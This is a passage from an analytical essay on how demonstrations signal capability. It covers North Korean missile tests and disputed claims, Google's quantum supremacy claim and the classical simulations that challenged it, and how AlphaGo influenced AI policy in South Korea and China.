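On 1 January 2018 Kim ordered the mass production of warheads and missiles, and offered to send a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea. He met the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, in April and Trump in Singapore in June. Before meeting Moon, he announced a halt to nuclear and ICBM tests, saying they were no longer necessary.

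People who credit the tests point to this order of events. They argue that testing gave Kim something he could offer to stop, and that Washington had a new reason to talk once a missile might reach American cities. Trump's officials credited sanctions. Their case gained support at Kim's second summit with Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019, where North Korea asked for relief from the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. The talks collapsed over how much North Korea would give up in return.

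Neither side can separate the effect of the tests from that of the sanctions, because the tests led to the sanctions. Moon's diplomacy and Trump's willingness to meet Kim also mattered. North Korea did not always need a test to get a deal. CNN's chronology lists one agreement in 1994, 12 years before the country's first nuclear test, and another in February 2007, four months after it. The tests probably made a summit more urgent for Washington, but they did not win Kim the sanctions relief he wanted.

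### The missile that may have had the wrong name

North Korea resumed ICBM launches in 2022. On 16 March a missile exploded soon after launch from Pyongyang. Eight days later North Korea announced the successful flight of a huge new missile, the Hwasong-17, which it said had reached a height of 6,248 kilometres. State television showed a film, edited like an action movie, of Kim in sunglasses directing the launch.

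South Korea's defence ministry told parliament on 29 March that the missile was really a Hwasong-15. The launch took place in mid-afternoon under cloud, but the film showed morning shadows and what looked like clearer weather. The ministry also said the engine had two nozzles, like the Hwasong-15's, while the new missile had four. It suggested that North Korea had lightened the payload to gain height. The ministry thought the North Korean government needed a quick success because people in Pyongyang had seen the earlier failure.

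The shadows are good evidence that the film included pictures from another day, but they do not show which missile flew. The engine evidence is more direct, though South Korea did not release the data behind it. Japan continued to describe the missile as the new type. The dispute lost most of its practical importance that November, when North Korea flew a Hwasong-17 to an altitude of about 6,040 kilometres.

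If South Korea was right, North Korea lied about which missile it launched, but the flight was real. Several countries tracked the missile by radar, so North Korea could not have made up its path. But North Korea controlled the film and the name, and only it knew the weight of the payload. A similar dispute followed in June 2024, when North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with several warheads. South Korea said the launch had failed and the claim was a deception.

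### New missiles up to November 2026

In 2023 North Korea began flying the Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel ICBM. Crews can launch it with less warning because they do not have to fuel it first. In October 2024 its successor, the Hwasong-19, climbed to about 7,690 kilometres, which is more than the earth's radius. The range formula has no solution in this case because a missile with enough speed to reach that height could put the same payload into orbit.

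The Hwasong-20 first appeared in a parade in October 2025, and state media called it the country's most powerful strategic weapon. A parade reveals even less about a missile's capability than a steep test flight, because the missile on display may be a mock-up, as Western analysts thought the ICBMs in a 2012 parade were.

In March 2026 North Korea reported a ground test of a solid-fuel engine with a thrust of 2,500 kilonewtons, up from about 1,970 the previous September. Lee Choon Geun, a South Korean missile expert, told CBS News that the claim could be "bluffing", because the report left out the total burning time. Observers had expected an ICBM launch after the September test, but it had not taken place by March.

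Most of the launches reported in 2026 involved shorter-range weapons. On 3 October North Korea fired a missile that it said flew 1,000 kilometres along a wavy path. Srugim's *אי אפשר ליירט אותו* reports that South Korea tracked it for just over 700 kilometres. Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said that South Korea and Japan had lost sight of it, which South Korea denied. A radar at sea level can detect an object at an altitude of 30 kilometres only out to about 620 kilometres, so it could lose a low-flying missile. But Japan watches from the other side of the sea, and its estimate was also about 300 kilometres below North Korea's claim.

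Later that month North Korea launched two kinds of cruise missile from a submarine, according to state media quoted in Zwirko's *North Korea says it tested submarine-launched cruise missiles* (2026). On 2 November it tested cruise missiles with cluster warheads, and two days later an air-defence missile. It had not carried out a seventh nuclear test. In January 2026 the world reached its longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945, according to KBS World's *CNN* (2026).

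### Who the tests are for

North Korean officials usually name Washington as their audience. They told Hecker in 2006 that without American pressure "there would have been no test". On 4 January 2026, just after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela, North Korea fired hypersonic missiles. Free Malaysia Today's *North Korea links missile launch to ‘recent geopolitical crisis’* (2026) quotes Kim as saying that the crisis showed why his nuclear forces had to prepare for war. Hong Min, a South Korean analyst, thought the launch was meant to show that North Korea would be harder to attack than Venezuela, according to Jurnalul's *Coreea de Nord a lansat rachete balistice în primul test din 2026* (2026).

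Short-range missiles can't reach the United States, but they threaten South Korea and the American forces based there. In its cruise missile drill of 4 November 2026, North Korea used a mock airfield as the target. A South Korean analyst quoted in HeadTopics' *북한 김정식, 새 대공미사일 및 순항미사일 시험발사 지시* (2026) thought this showed that it intended to destroy runways and the South Korean and American aircraft gathered on them.

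The advance notice in 2006 shows that North Korea also considered China's reaction. The 2017 hydrogen bomb test fell on the day China's president, Xi Jinping, opened an international summit, and the January 2026 launch came hours before South Korea's president left for Beijing. This timing is weaker evidence, because with so many launches and meetings, some will coincide by chance.

Kim also displays weapons at home. In October 2026 he opened a museum of missiles and drones (Zwirko, 2026, *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum*). Officials and officers who see these weapons may conclude that Kim's policy is working, but outsiders have little evidence of what they believe. The choice of which launches to broadcast at home is more revealing. HeadTopics reports that domestic media did not cover three launches around the start of November that Kim had not attended, although the state news agency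 told foreigners about them. Those launches can hardly have been meant to impress the North Korean public.

Foreign buyers may also be watching. North Korea sold missiles to Pakistan in the 1990s, including the model that Pakistan renamed the Ghauri. In The Straits Times' *North Korea fires unidentified projectile towards sea off its east coast* (2026), Lee says the frequent tests could be preparation for bulk exports to Russia or, more simply, for mass production for North Korea's own use, which would require just as many tests. Russia has fired North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine since the end of 2023, and buyers can learn more from their performance there than from a launch into the sea.

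## Google's quantum supremacy claim and its challengers

In October 2019, Google announced that Sycamore, an experimental quantum chip, had taken 200 seconds to do a computation that would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. Its main claim was about what other people's machines could not do, whereas the height a North Korean missile reaches doesn't depend on what other countries can launch.

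Google called this quantum supremacy, a term the physicist John Preskill used in 2012 for the point at which a quantum computer performs a task that no ordinary computer could do in a reasonable time. Many researchers now say "quantum advantage" instead. The task does not have to be useful, and Preskill wrote in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) that Sycamore's task was of no interest except for demonstrating quantum supremacy.

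An ordinary, or classical, computer stores each bit as either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. A complete description of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra qubit doubles its length. Sycamore had 53 working qubits, so a complete description of them takes 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, numbers.

### How random circuit sampling works

Sycamore's task was random circuit sampling, in which a chip carries out a randomly generated sequence of operations, called gates. The longest sequences, or circuits, had 20 rounds. In each round, the chip applied a randomly chosen gate to every qubit and then a gate to neighbouring pairs, which linked their states. After the last round, it measured all 53 qubits to get a string of zeros and ones. It repeated the same circuit a million times.

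Quantum interference makes some strings likelier than others, as Martinis and Boixo (2019), in *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, explained when they announced the result for Google. A machine that runs the circuit properly should therefore produce the likely strings more often. Researchers check this with a score called the linear cross-entropy:

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the strings produced) − 1

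Suppose a two-qubit circuit should produce 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. A machine that picks strings uniformly at random gets an average ideal probability of 0.25 and scores 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine gets an average of 0.365 and scores 0.46. (On large random circuits a perfect machine scores about 1.) A cheating machine that printed 00 every time would score 1, more than the perfect machine, so a good score alone does not prove that the samples are right.

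Sycamore scored about 0.002 on its hardest circuits. Its output resembled a mixture in which one string in 500 came from the right distribution and the rest were noise. Nobody can tell which strings are the correct ones, but in a large sample, the strings that the circuit makes more likely appear slightly more often than they would from noise alone. With N samples, chance moves the score by about 1/√N. This variation is 0.002 for 250,000 samples, as large as the signal, and 0.001 for a million. Google therefore needed a great many samples, which the chip could produce in minutes.

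The score was so low because small errors accumulate. According to *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), the hardest circuits had 430 two-qubit gates and 1,113 single-qubit gates. Each two-qubit gate failed about 0.6 per cent of the time and each measurement about 4 per cent. The chance of avoiding both kinds of error throughout a run is 0.994⁴³⁰ × 0.96⁵³, or about 0.9 per cent, and errors in the single-qubit gates reduce it to roughly 0.2 per cent. Martinis and Boixo took the match between this prediction and the measured score as evidence that no unexpected physics was degrading the chip.

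Calculating the score requires the ideal probabilities, and Google chose circuits for which computing them was supposed to be infeasible. It therefore measured the score on smaller or simpler circuits that classical computers could handle and assumed the pattern held for the hard ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, considered this extrapolation its main weakness. Google also put its samples online in case others later found a way to check them.

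### From 10,000 years to two and a half days

Google's paper leaked in September 2019, a month before publication. On 21 October IBM, which had its own 53-qubit processor, rejected the claim in a blog post, saying "the goal has not been met" (Hackett, 2019, *IBM Disputes Google's Leaked 'Quantum Supremacy' Claim*).

Google had assumed a classical method that uses little memory but takes a very long time. IBM's Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, proposed writing the whole quantum state to the hard disks of Summit, then the fastest supercomputer. At eight bytes for each of its 9 quadrillion numbers, the state would take up about 72 petabytes, and Summit had 250. They never ran the simulation, but they estimated that it would take about two and a half days and be far more accurate than Sycamore.

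In *Quantum supremacy*, a post written the day Google's paper appeared, Aaronson sided with Google, though he thought IBM's analysis was basically right. Google's three minutes was still about 1,200 times faster than IBM's two and a half days. Simulating two more qubits would have filled Summit's disks, and simulating 70 in total would have taken enough Summits to fill a city. He compared supremacy to eradicating measles, which people might achieve, lose and achieve again, and had never expected it to be a single, permanent achievement like the moon landing.

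Google's team also expected the 10,000-year estimate to fall. In *Achieving Quantum Supremacy* (Fernandez, 2019), Brooks Foxen, a graduate student who worked on Sycamore, said that better classical hardware and algorithms would probably reduce it, but that Sycamore's speed advantage of 1.5 billion times left a large margin.

### How classical computers caught up

Google's lead was gone within five years. Most of the challengers treated the circuit as a tensor network, a web of small tables of numbers that a computer multiplies together. The order of multiplication makes an enormous difference to the amount of computation required, and researchers kept finding better orders.

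The challengers also made use of Sycamore's errors, because a simulation only had to match the chip's low accuracy. Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021), in *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, cut eight links in the network. Each cut made the calculation easier but halved its fidelity, a measure of how closely a quantum state matches the ideal one. The eight cuts reduced the fidelity to 1/256, or about 0.0039, and a further small approximation lowered it to about 0.0037, still above Sycamore's 0.002.

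Some of the faster simulations did an easier task than Sycamore, whose strings were independent of one another. In *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, Pan and Zhang (2021) generated a million strings that scored very well but all shared some of their digits. A team using China's Sunway supercomputer took only 304 seconds, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026), but its samples were correlated in the same way. In *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to claim to have produced independent samples faster than the chip.

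| Simulation | Hardware | Time | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pednault and colleagues, 2019 | Summit and its disks | 2.5 days (estimate) | None, as they never ran it |
| Pan and Zhang, March 2021 | 60 graphics processors | 5 days | 1 million, correlated, score 0.739 |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2021 | 512 graphics processors | About 15 hours | 1 million, independent, fidelity 0.0037 |
| Sunway team, 2021 | 41.9 million processor cores | 304 seconds | 1 million, correlated |
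| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 1,432 graphics processors | 86.4 seconds | 3 million, independent, score 0.002 |

Sycamore needed 600 seconds for three million samples, so Zhao and colleagues were about seven times faster. They call their work the first unambiguous refutation of Google's claim, but they matched the score partly by using a milder version of the trick in the two-qubit example. They calculated rough probabilities for 1,024 times as many strings as they needed and kept the most likely ones, which multiplied the score by about 7. The underlying simulation's fidelity was therefore several times lower than the chip's. The simulation also used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with the 4.3 they report for Sycamore.

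Google's 10,000-year estimate for a classical computer was far too high. It was based on the best method Google had considered, and nobody had proved that a better one could not exist. Every claim of this kind has the same weakness, because it compares a measured time for the quantum chip with a forecast of the fastest classical method other people will find.

The simulations that weakened Google's supremacy claim also strengthened the evidence that Sycamore worked. They let researchers calculate the ideal probabilities, which Google could not do, and score the 2019 samples directly. The result agreed with Google's estimate. Google had also published those samples two years before anyone could produce equivalent ones. The demonstration was close to an index, in Jervis's sense, of Google's ability to build a working quantum processor.

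Google's claim was also relatively easy to check. Anyone with enough graphics processors could test it, whereas a government needs radar or satellites to test a claim about a missile. Rivals had strong reasons to try. Two of Zhao's co-authors, Jian-Wei Pan and Chao-Yang Lu, led the group at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) that was building competing quantum machines.

### Gil Kalai's doubts about the data

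IBM accepted that Sycamore had done what Google said and disputed only the comparison with classical supercomputers. Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, doubted the experiment itself. He had predicted for years that noise would prevent quantum supremacy in any machine without error correction, which uses many qubits to protect the information in one. In a 2026 interview with Quantum Computing Report, he acknowledged that the 2019 result, if it stands, directly refutes his conjecture.

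In the weeks after the leak, Kalai argued that Google would have to retract the paper. He said Google had never compared the full set of probabilities on a small number of qubits, where doing so is easy. Aaronson replied that Google had done this in a 2018 paper. Kalai also suspected that the team had to recalibrate the chip for each circuit, which might have let information about the right answer influence the result. Martinis told Aaronson that once the chip was calibrated, it could run any circuit. Aaronson concluded that the objections had no scientific merit, although on calibration he was relying on the word of Martinis, who ran the experiment.

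Kalai then turned to the published data and, with two co-authors, set out his reservations in *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023). A further paper followed in December 2025. According to a summary by dyb in *Paper*, Kalai and his colleagues could not reproduce Google's fidelity predictions from the error rates of individual components, and found discrepancies of 40 to 50 per cent on parts of the circuits. They also complained that none of the leading groups had released enough raw data.

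If Kalai is right about the predictions, Google understood its chip's errors less well than it said, which would weaken the argument that everything behaved according to theory. It would not undermine the score, which others have since calculated from the samples. Other teams have also repeated the experiment on different hardware, so a mistake peculiar to Google's laboratory could hardly account for all of the results.

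### The Chinese machines

In December 2020 the USTC group announced Jiuzhang, which sends light through a network of optical parts and records where the photons come out. Generating these patterns with the right frequencies, a task called boson sampling, is hard for a classical computer. Scott Aaronson said in an interview, summarized in Inside Quantum Technology's *Asia Times Interviews Scott Aaronson*, that the team could publish a full description of the system and challenge sceptics to reproduce the results.

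Sceptics have largely managed to simulate boson sampling experiments on classical computers. The computation required depends mainly on how many photons the detectors record, and boson sampling machines lose many photons on the way. A later classical method exploited these losses, much as the Sycamore simulations exploited errors. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, reports that researchers have simulated every boson sampling experiment except one very recent one.

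USTC also repeated Google's test. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) describes Zuchongzhi, a chip that sampled 56-qubit circuits in about 1.2 hours. The team estimated that the best supercomputer would need at least eight years for this task, which they judged to be 100 to 1,000 times harder to simulate than Sycamore's. By those figures, a supercomputer could have done Sycamore's task in between three days and a month, compared with Google's estimate of 10,000 years.

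Within months, other researchers estimated that a few thousand graphics processors could simulate Zuchongzhi's experiment in days. USTC responded by moving to 83 qubits, and Google moved to 70. According to Hangleiter, nobody has simulated either larger experiment.

### Results that someone else can check

Larger circuits restored the quantum lead but made the results harder to verify. If no classical computer can simulate a circuit, none can calculate its score either. Experimenters therefore extrapolate the score of an 83-qubit experiment from smaller ones, and sceptics have to trust that extrapolation.

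Google offered a way around the verification problem in October 2025 with Quantum Echoes, a calculation run on Willow, the chip it had introduced in December 2024. Willow ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. The result is a single number, rather than the many bit strings that random circuit sampling produces, so a second quantum computer of similar quality should get the same answer. Google's *Our quantum hardware* calls this "verifiable quantum advantage". Science News' *Quantum 'echoes' reveal the potential of Google's quantum computer* more cautiously describes a calculation with the potential for efficient verification.

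Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Willow was 13,000 times faster than the best supercomputer, according to Constellation Research. This lead is much smaller than the 1.5-billion-fold lead Google claimed in 2019, and an algorithmic improvement like those that overtook Sycamore would eliminate it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google's Quantum Echoes Algorithm Sparks Controversy Over Claims* quotes the physicist Dries Sels, who credits Google with thorough tests against classical methods but says it is difficult to prove that no better classical method exists. Google also used Quantum Echoes to predict features of real molecules and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements, but only for molecules that classical computers can already handle.

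Other companies' claims met the same kind of challenge. In 2023 IBM, which had disputed Google's 2019 claim, reported a simulation of magnetism on 127 qubits that the classical methods it tried could not match. Other researchers then reproduced the results on classical computers. In March 2025 D-Wave, a Canadian company, claimed that one of its specialized quantum machines had simulated magnetic materials in minutes, a task it said would take a leading supercomputer nearly a million years. Groups in New York and Lausanne soon reported classical simulations of parts of the problem, and D-Wave replied that these simulations had not covered its largest and hardest cases.

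Before D-Wave's 2025 claim, Aaronson had explained that he distrusted the company's earlier claims because he had seen no convincing argument that its speedup would grow with the size of the machine. He cared more about that growth than about how large the speedup was. He had reason to expect it with random circuits, because the description of the quantum state doubles in size with every added qubit.

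A newer approach uses circuits with a hidden structure that lets the experimenter test the quality of the output without simulating the whole circuit. One team posted its circuits and samples on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where quantum and classical groups compare results on identical problems. In November 2026, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* presented a classical challenge to this approach too.

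### Where the dispute stood in 2026

Hangleiter, a physicist who has worked on these experiments, informally polled quantum computing researchers and found that fewer than half believed anyone had achieved quantum advantage. Many had dismissed the effort when classical computers caught up with Sycamore, and had not followed the later experiments. He thinks they are mistaken. The company Quantinuum has run random circuits on 56 and then 98 qubits with far fewer errors than Google. Its fidelity is around 10 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the superconducting chips, so an approximate classical simulation has to be much more accurate to match its results.

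Hangleiter compares the sampling experiments to the 1980s tests of quantum entanglement, which convinced most physicists although contrived explanations remained possible. Researchers have found a similar loophole in the sampling experiments. Efficient classical programs called spoofers can earn scores of the same order as the noisier chips without coming close to the right quantum state. Hangleiter answers that the score tracks the fidelity closely when the error rate is low enough for the number of qubits, and that the recent experiments are well within that range. He assumes that the experimenters have described their errors honestly and accurately, which is a normal assumption in physics, but a customer renting a quantum computer from a stranger would want stronger evidence.

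In a July 2026 preprint, the philosopher Amit Hagar argued that every flagship demonstration on noisy quantum (NISQ) machines except Quantum Echoes had, within 18 months, been reproduced classically, found to have an easy structure, or undermined by a theorem. Aaronson replied in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that the sampling experiments have clearly been beyond any existing classical computer since about 2024.

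In the comments under Aaronson's post, he and Hagar disagreed less than their titles suggest. Hagar conceded that nobody has reproduced the samples from the latest experiments, and that the theorem he relied on rests on an unproven assumption. Aaronson conceded that noisy machines cannot keep their lead indefinitely as they grow, and that directly checking the samples looks as hard as faking them. Both want to see a large machine with error correction. The evidence so far favours Aaronson on what today's classical computers can do, but the Sycamore case is a reason to expect that this judgement may not hold for long.

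### What governments did

Politicians took notice of the 2019 claim. Aaronson (2019), in *Archive for October, 2019*, recalled that Andrew Yang, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, tweeted that no code was now uncrackable, and that Ivanka Trump gave part of the credit to her father's administration. Google had been working towards the experiment since 2015. The federal government contributed through researchers at NASA and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who supplied the 10,000-year estimate, according to Research Professional News' *Public-private partnership yields politically and technically important bragging rights*.

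Yang's mistake resembles the 1957 belief that Sputnik proved the Soviet Union had a finished missile. Sycamore could not break any code in use. Hangleiter estimated in 2026 that breaking one would take thousands of error-corrected qubits performing billions of operations, while existing machines still had a few hundred noisy qubits.

Both the United States and China had large quantum programmes before Google's announcement. China launched Micius, a satellite for quantum communication, in August 2016, and made quantum computing a priority in the five-year plan that began that year. Pan and Lu's group posted a boson sampling result with 14 detected photons just before Google's publication. In the United States, Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018, which authorized about $1.2 billion over five years. The Energy Department was carrying out that law when it announced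 five quantum research centres in August 2020, ten months after Google's claim.

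## AlphaGo and the government plans that followed it

AlphaGo, an earlier demonstration by Google's DeepMind, seemed to influence governments much more quickly than Google's quantum result did. The program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in a match that ended on 15 March 2016, and two days later the South Korean government said it would spend 1 trillion won on AI. In July 2017 China issued a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many people have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

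DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought in 2014, wanted to solve a famous scientific problem and was not addressing either government. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) quotes its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that Go had been "the grand challenge, or holy grail if you like" of AI since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Google also gained publicity, but no rival state had set out to impress Seoul or Beijing.

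### How AlphaGo worked and what its wins proved

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. *AlphaGo의 인공지능* (Kim, An and Chu, 2016), a report published by a state-funded South Korean software institute a month before the Lee match, explained that Go was so hard for computers because there are too many moves to search and it is difficult to judge who is ahead. A player typically has about 250 legal moves in Go and about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead involves about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. A chess program can also roughly judge who is winning by counting pieces, whereas the value of a Go stone may become clear only a hundred moves later.

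DeepMind tackled both problems with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions of numbers to fit examples. One network studied strong players' games and learned to give each possible move a probability. Another learned, from games that AlphaGo had played against itself, to estimate the chance of winning from any position. A search procedure then explored thousands of possible continuations. At each step it picked the move with the highest total of

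average result so far + bonus, where the bonus is proportional to p / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability the network gave the move, and n is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with four times the bonus of a move with 0.1. After nine tries, its bonus is a tenth of its original size, which is smaller than the other move's bonus if that move is still untried. The search therefore starts with moves a strong player would consider, but turns to less obvious ones if the first moves lead to poor positions.

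AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and later beat Lee Sedol 4–1, losing only the fourth game. In May 2017 an improved version beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

DeepMind could hardly have faked these results. The moves of each game were public, so anyone could replay them and check who had won. Lee and Ke were trying to win, and nobody knew of a human strong enough to be secretly supplying AlphaGo's moves. In a June 2016 report by SBS Biz, Yang Jae-ho, secretary general of South Korea's Go association, called the match slightly unfair because Lee had known nothing about his opponent, but he did not dispute the result.

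Five games are a small sample, though. A program exactly as good as Lee would win at least four out of five about 19 per cent of the time. Around New Year 2017, AlphaGo removed most of the remaining doubt by winning 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Its record was strong evidence of its skill at Go but much weaker evidence of what AI could do for an economy or an army, which was what governments cared about.

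### South Korea's trillion won

South Koreans took Lee's defeat hard. "Many people drank alcohol," a newspaper's Go correspondent said after one of the games, according to the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*. On 17 March President Park Geun-hye met officials and AI experts and called AlphaGo a wake-up call. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes the meeting as "hastily-arranged". The same day, her government promised 1 trillion won, about $840 million, by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, agreed to join a new research institute, each investing about 3 billion won, according to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*. A parliamentary election was four weeks away, so ministers also had a political reason to be seen responding.

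Officials had planned some of this before Park's meeting. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* had already reported that the science ministry would support such an institute in the first half of the year and had decided to speed up its existing AI work. In 2013 the ministry had promised that a computer would be the country's quiz champion by 2017.

Most of the promised trillion won was not new money either. The government had already budgeted 135 billion won for AI in 2016, and Lee Dong-wook (2016), a researcher at the state institute that evaluates research spending, calculated that on the existing trend it would have spent 744 billion by 2020. The promise therefore added about 260 billion won, or roughly $215 million, over five years.

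The calculation depends on a broad definition of AI, because more than a third of the 2016 budget went to brain science. Only 2.9 billion won went to machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, although the experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked it the most important core technology. He also described fierce competition for the new grants, in which some applicants gave existing projects an AI "skin". In August the government approved a 768-billion-won AI project, but it is unclear how much of that overlapped with the March promise.

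Many scientists expected the state to hinder their work. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AI economy*, the editorial writer Rah Hyun-cheol said researchers did not seem thrilled, because official support often came with meddling and demands for fast results. He recalled K-Tube, a government-backed service that appeared six months after YouTube took off and few people remember. Five leading universities had jointly protested against a funding system that rewarded the quantity of research. Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the science university KAIST, told ETNews that open-source challenge projects would do more for the field than large state-led ones. He also wanted the government to change its rules on data and cloud computing.

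The economist Park Dae-keun told the NZ Herald that officials had paid little attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it had since become "a popular government catchphrase". The 2016 budget shows he was exaggerating, since parliament had passed it before the match. But the match clearly influenced when the government acted and how much it promised. The president's message in the Government of the Republic of Korea's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) still mentioned AlphaGo.

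The sums were small by later standards. On 17 March 2026, exactly ten years after Park's announcement, the science ministry presented plans to invest 10 trillion won in AI in one year, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*.

### The case for a Chinese Sputnik moment

The best-known advocate of comparing AlphaGo's effect on China to Sputnik's on the United States is Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he wrote that more than 280 million people in China watched the Lee Sedol match, which would be about one in five of the population. He described an AI "fever" that began overnight, and noted that the central government issued its plan less than two months after Ke's last defeat. By his figures, Chinese investors supplied 48 per cent of the world's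 venture funding for AI in 2017, overtaking Americans for the first time.

Kai-Fu Lee conceded that the excitement did not quite match the American reaction to Sputnik, and that some start-ups had simply rebranded themselves as AI companies. He also had a financial interest in the boom he described. But other sources also point to public interest. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) reports that Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" reached their 2016 peak right after AlphaGo's victory. MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* reports that as many as 120 students turned up for a machine-learning course with 60 places at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

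There is less evidence about the government's own thinking. Two professors who had advised it on AI told The New York Times that the Go defeats had influenced the 2017 plan. Other writers repeated this claim more or less strongly. Quartz wrote that the defeats "played a role", while an article carried by the think tank CNAS (2017) said that they had galvanized politicians. Ding described an immediate reconsideration of strategy. All three accounts rely on the same two unnamed professors, so they add no evidence. The professors were well placed to know, but people who have worked on a plan may also be inclined to dramatize its origin.

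A workshop in April 2016 is better evidence. According to Ding, thinkers from the Chinese military's main research academy and its high command met there to discuss what the Lee match meant for military command and decision-making. The national plan was still more than a year away, so the participants had no plan to justify.

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, the American defence analyst Gregory Allen wrote that Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He thought China had learned the same two things about AI from AlphaGo. Allen was urging Washington to spend more on AI research, and his case was stronger if China was a determined rival.

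### What Beijing had already planned

The order of events makes a simple story about AlphaGo hard to defend.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | China starts a 15-year science plan with 16 large national projects |
| 2015 | China adopts the "Internet Plus" and "Made in China 2025" policies |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 new science megaprojects, none of them for AI |
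| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds AI as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China issues its national AI plan |

The Ke match came too late to have started the national plan. According to a translation of the Chinese State Council's *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the government finished the text on 8 July, only six weeks after Ke's last game. By then AI had been a megaproject for months, and Quartz reports that in February the state planning commission promised to fund a national deep-learning laboratory under the search company Baidu.

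The Lee match came early enough to have influenced the May 2016 plan, the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. But in CSET's translation, the agencies that wrote the plan present it as a way of carrying out the 2015 Internet Plus policy. MIT Technology Review reported that China had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. That figure probably comes from this plan, but Ding describes the plan's goal as a target size for the AI market, not a sum of public money.

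Four months after Lee's defeat, the government left AI off its list of megaprojects, which counts against the idea that AlphaGo prompted an immediate change of strategy. The government may have settled the list before the match, but it added AI only after the White House reports. Some analysts saw similarities between those reports and the 2017 plan, and Ding considers it a reasonable hypothesis that the Americans partly inspired the plan. He adds that this hypothesis may rest on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that another country interprets events and reacts to them as one's own would.

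Other governments were also writing AI plans. A list compiled by SPRi, the South Korean software institute, includes a Japanese strategy council in April 2016 and three American reports that autumn and winter. Kai-Fu Lee himself says that most Americans barely noticed the match, yet the United States published a national AI strategy nine months before China did. Rapid progress in machine learning, of which AlphaGo was only the most visible example, could have led all these governments to act.

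Chinese officials explained the 2017 plan in economic terms. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), the vice minister of science, Wang Zhigang, called it a major step in the country's innovation-driven development strategy. The government wanted the core AI industry's output to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, ten times its estimated 2017 output, and 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

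*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) offered two further explanations. Rogier Creemers saw the plan as a product of central planning and "not a moonshot", because it listed many goals but contained little about how to reach them. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, had pushed the plan to keep itself relevant. Ding's account of the bureaucracy supports this second explanation. Four agencies shared responsibility for AI under the 2016 plan, but the 2017 plan put the new coordinating office inside the ministry.

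Ding judges that AlphaGo was a turning point in how China viewed AI, but that the 2017 plan formalized work already under way in ministries, cities and companies. The dates fit this account better than the claim that a Go match started China's AI effort. American leaders had similarly used Sputnik to advance an education bill they were already preparing.

### The match that China did not broadcast

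Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* reported that Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat. In 1957, American politicians and newspapers had spread alarm over Sputnik, and public pressure helped to change policy. If Chinese leaders had wanted to use AlphaGo to rally the public behind an AI programme, they could have let people watch. The ban suggests that they were more worried about embarrassment, though the defeat may still have influenced officials privately.

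The Sputnik comparison also suited people with different interests. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. She argued that international investors and a state focused on development had come to talk about AI in much the same way, although practice varied a good deal. A story about a national awakening could help an investor raise money and a ministry defend its budget. In January 2025, American commentators also widely applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to the Chinese AI model DeepSeek, according to American Affairs.

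### Telling a cause from a justification

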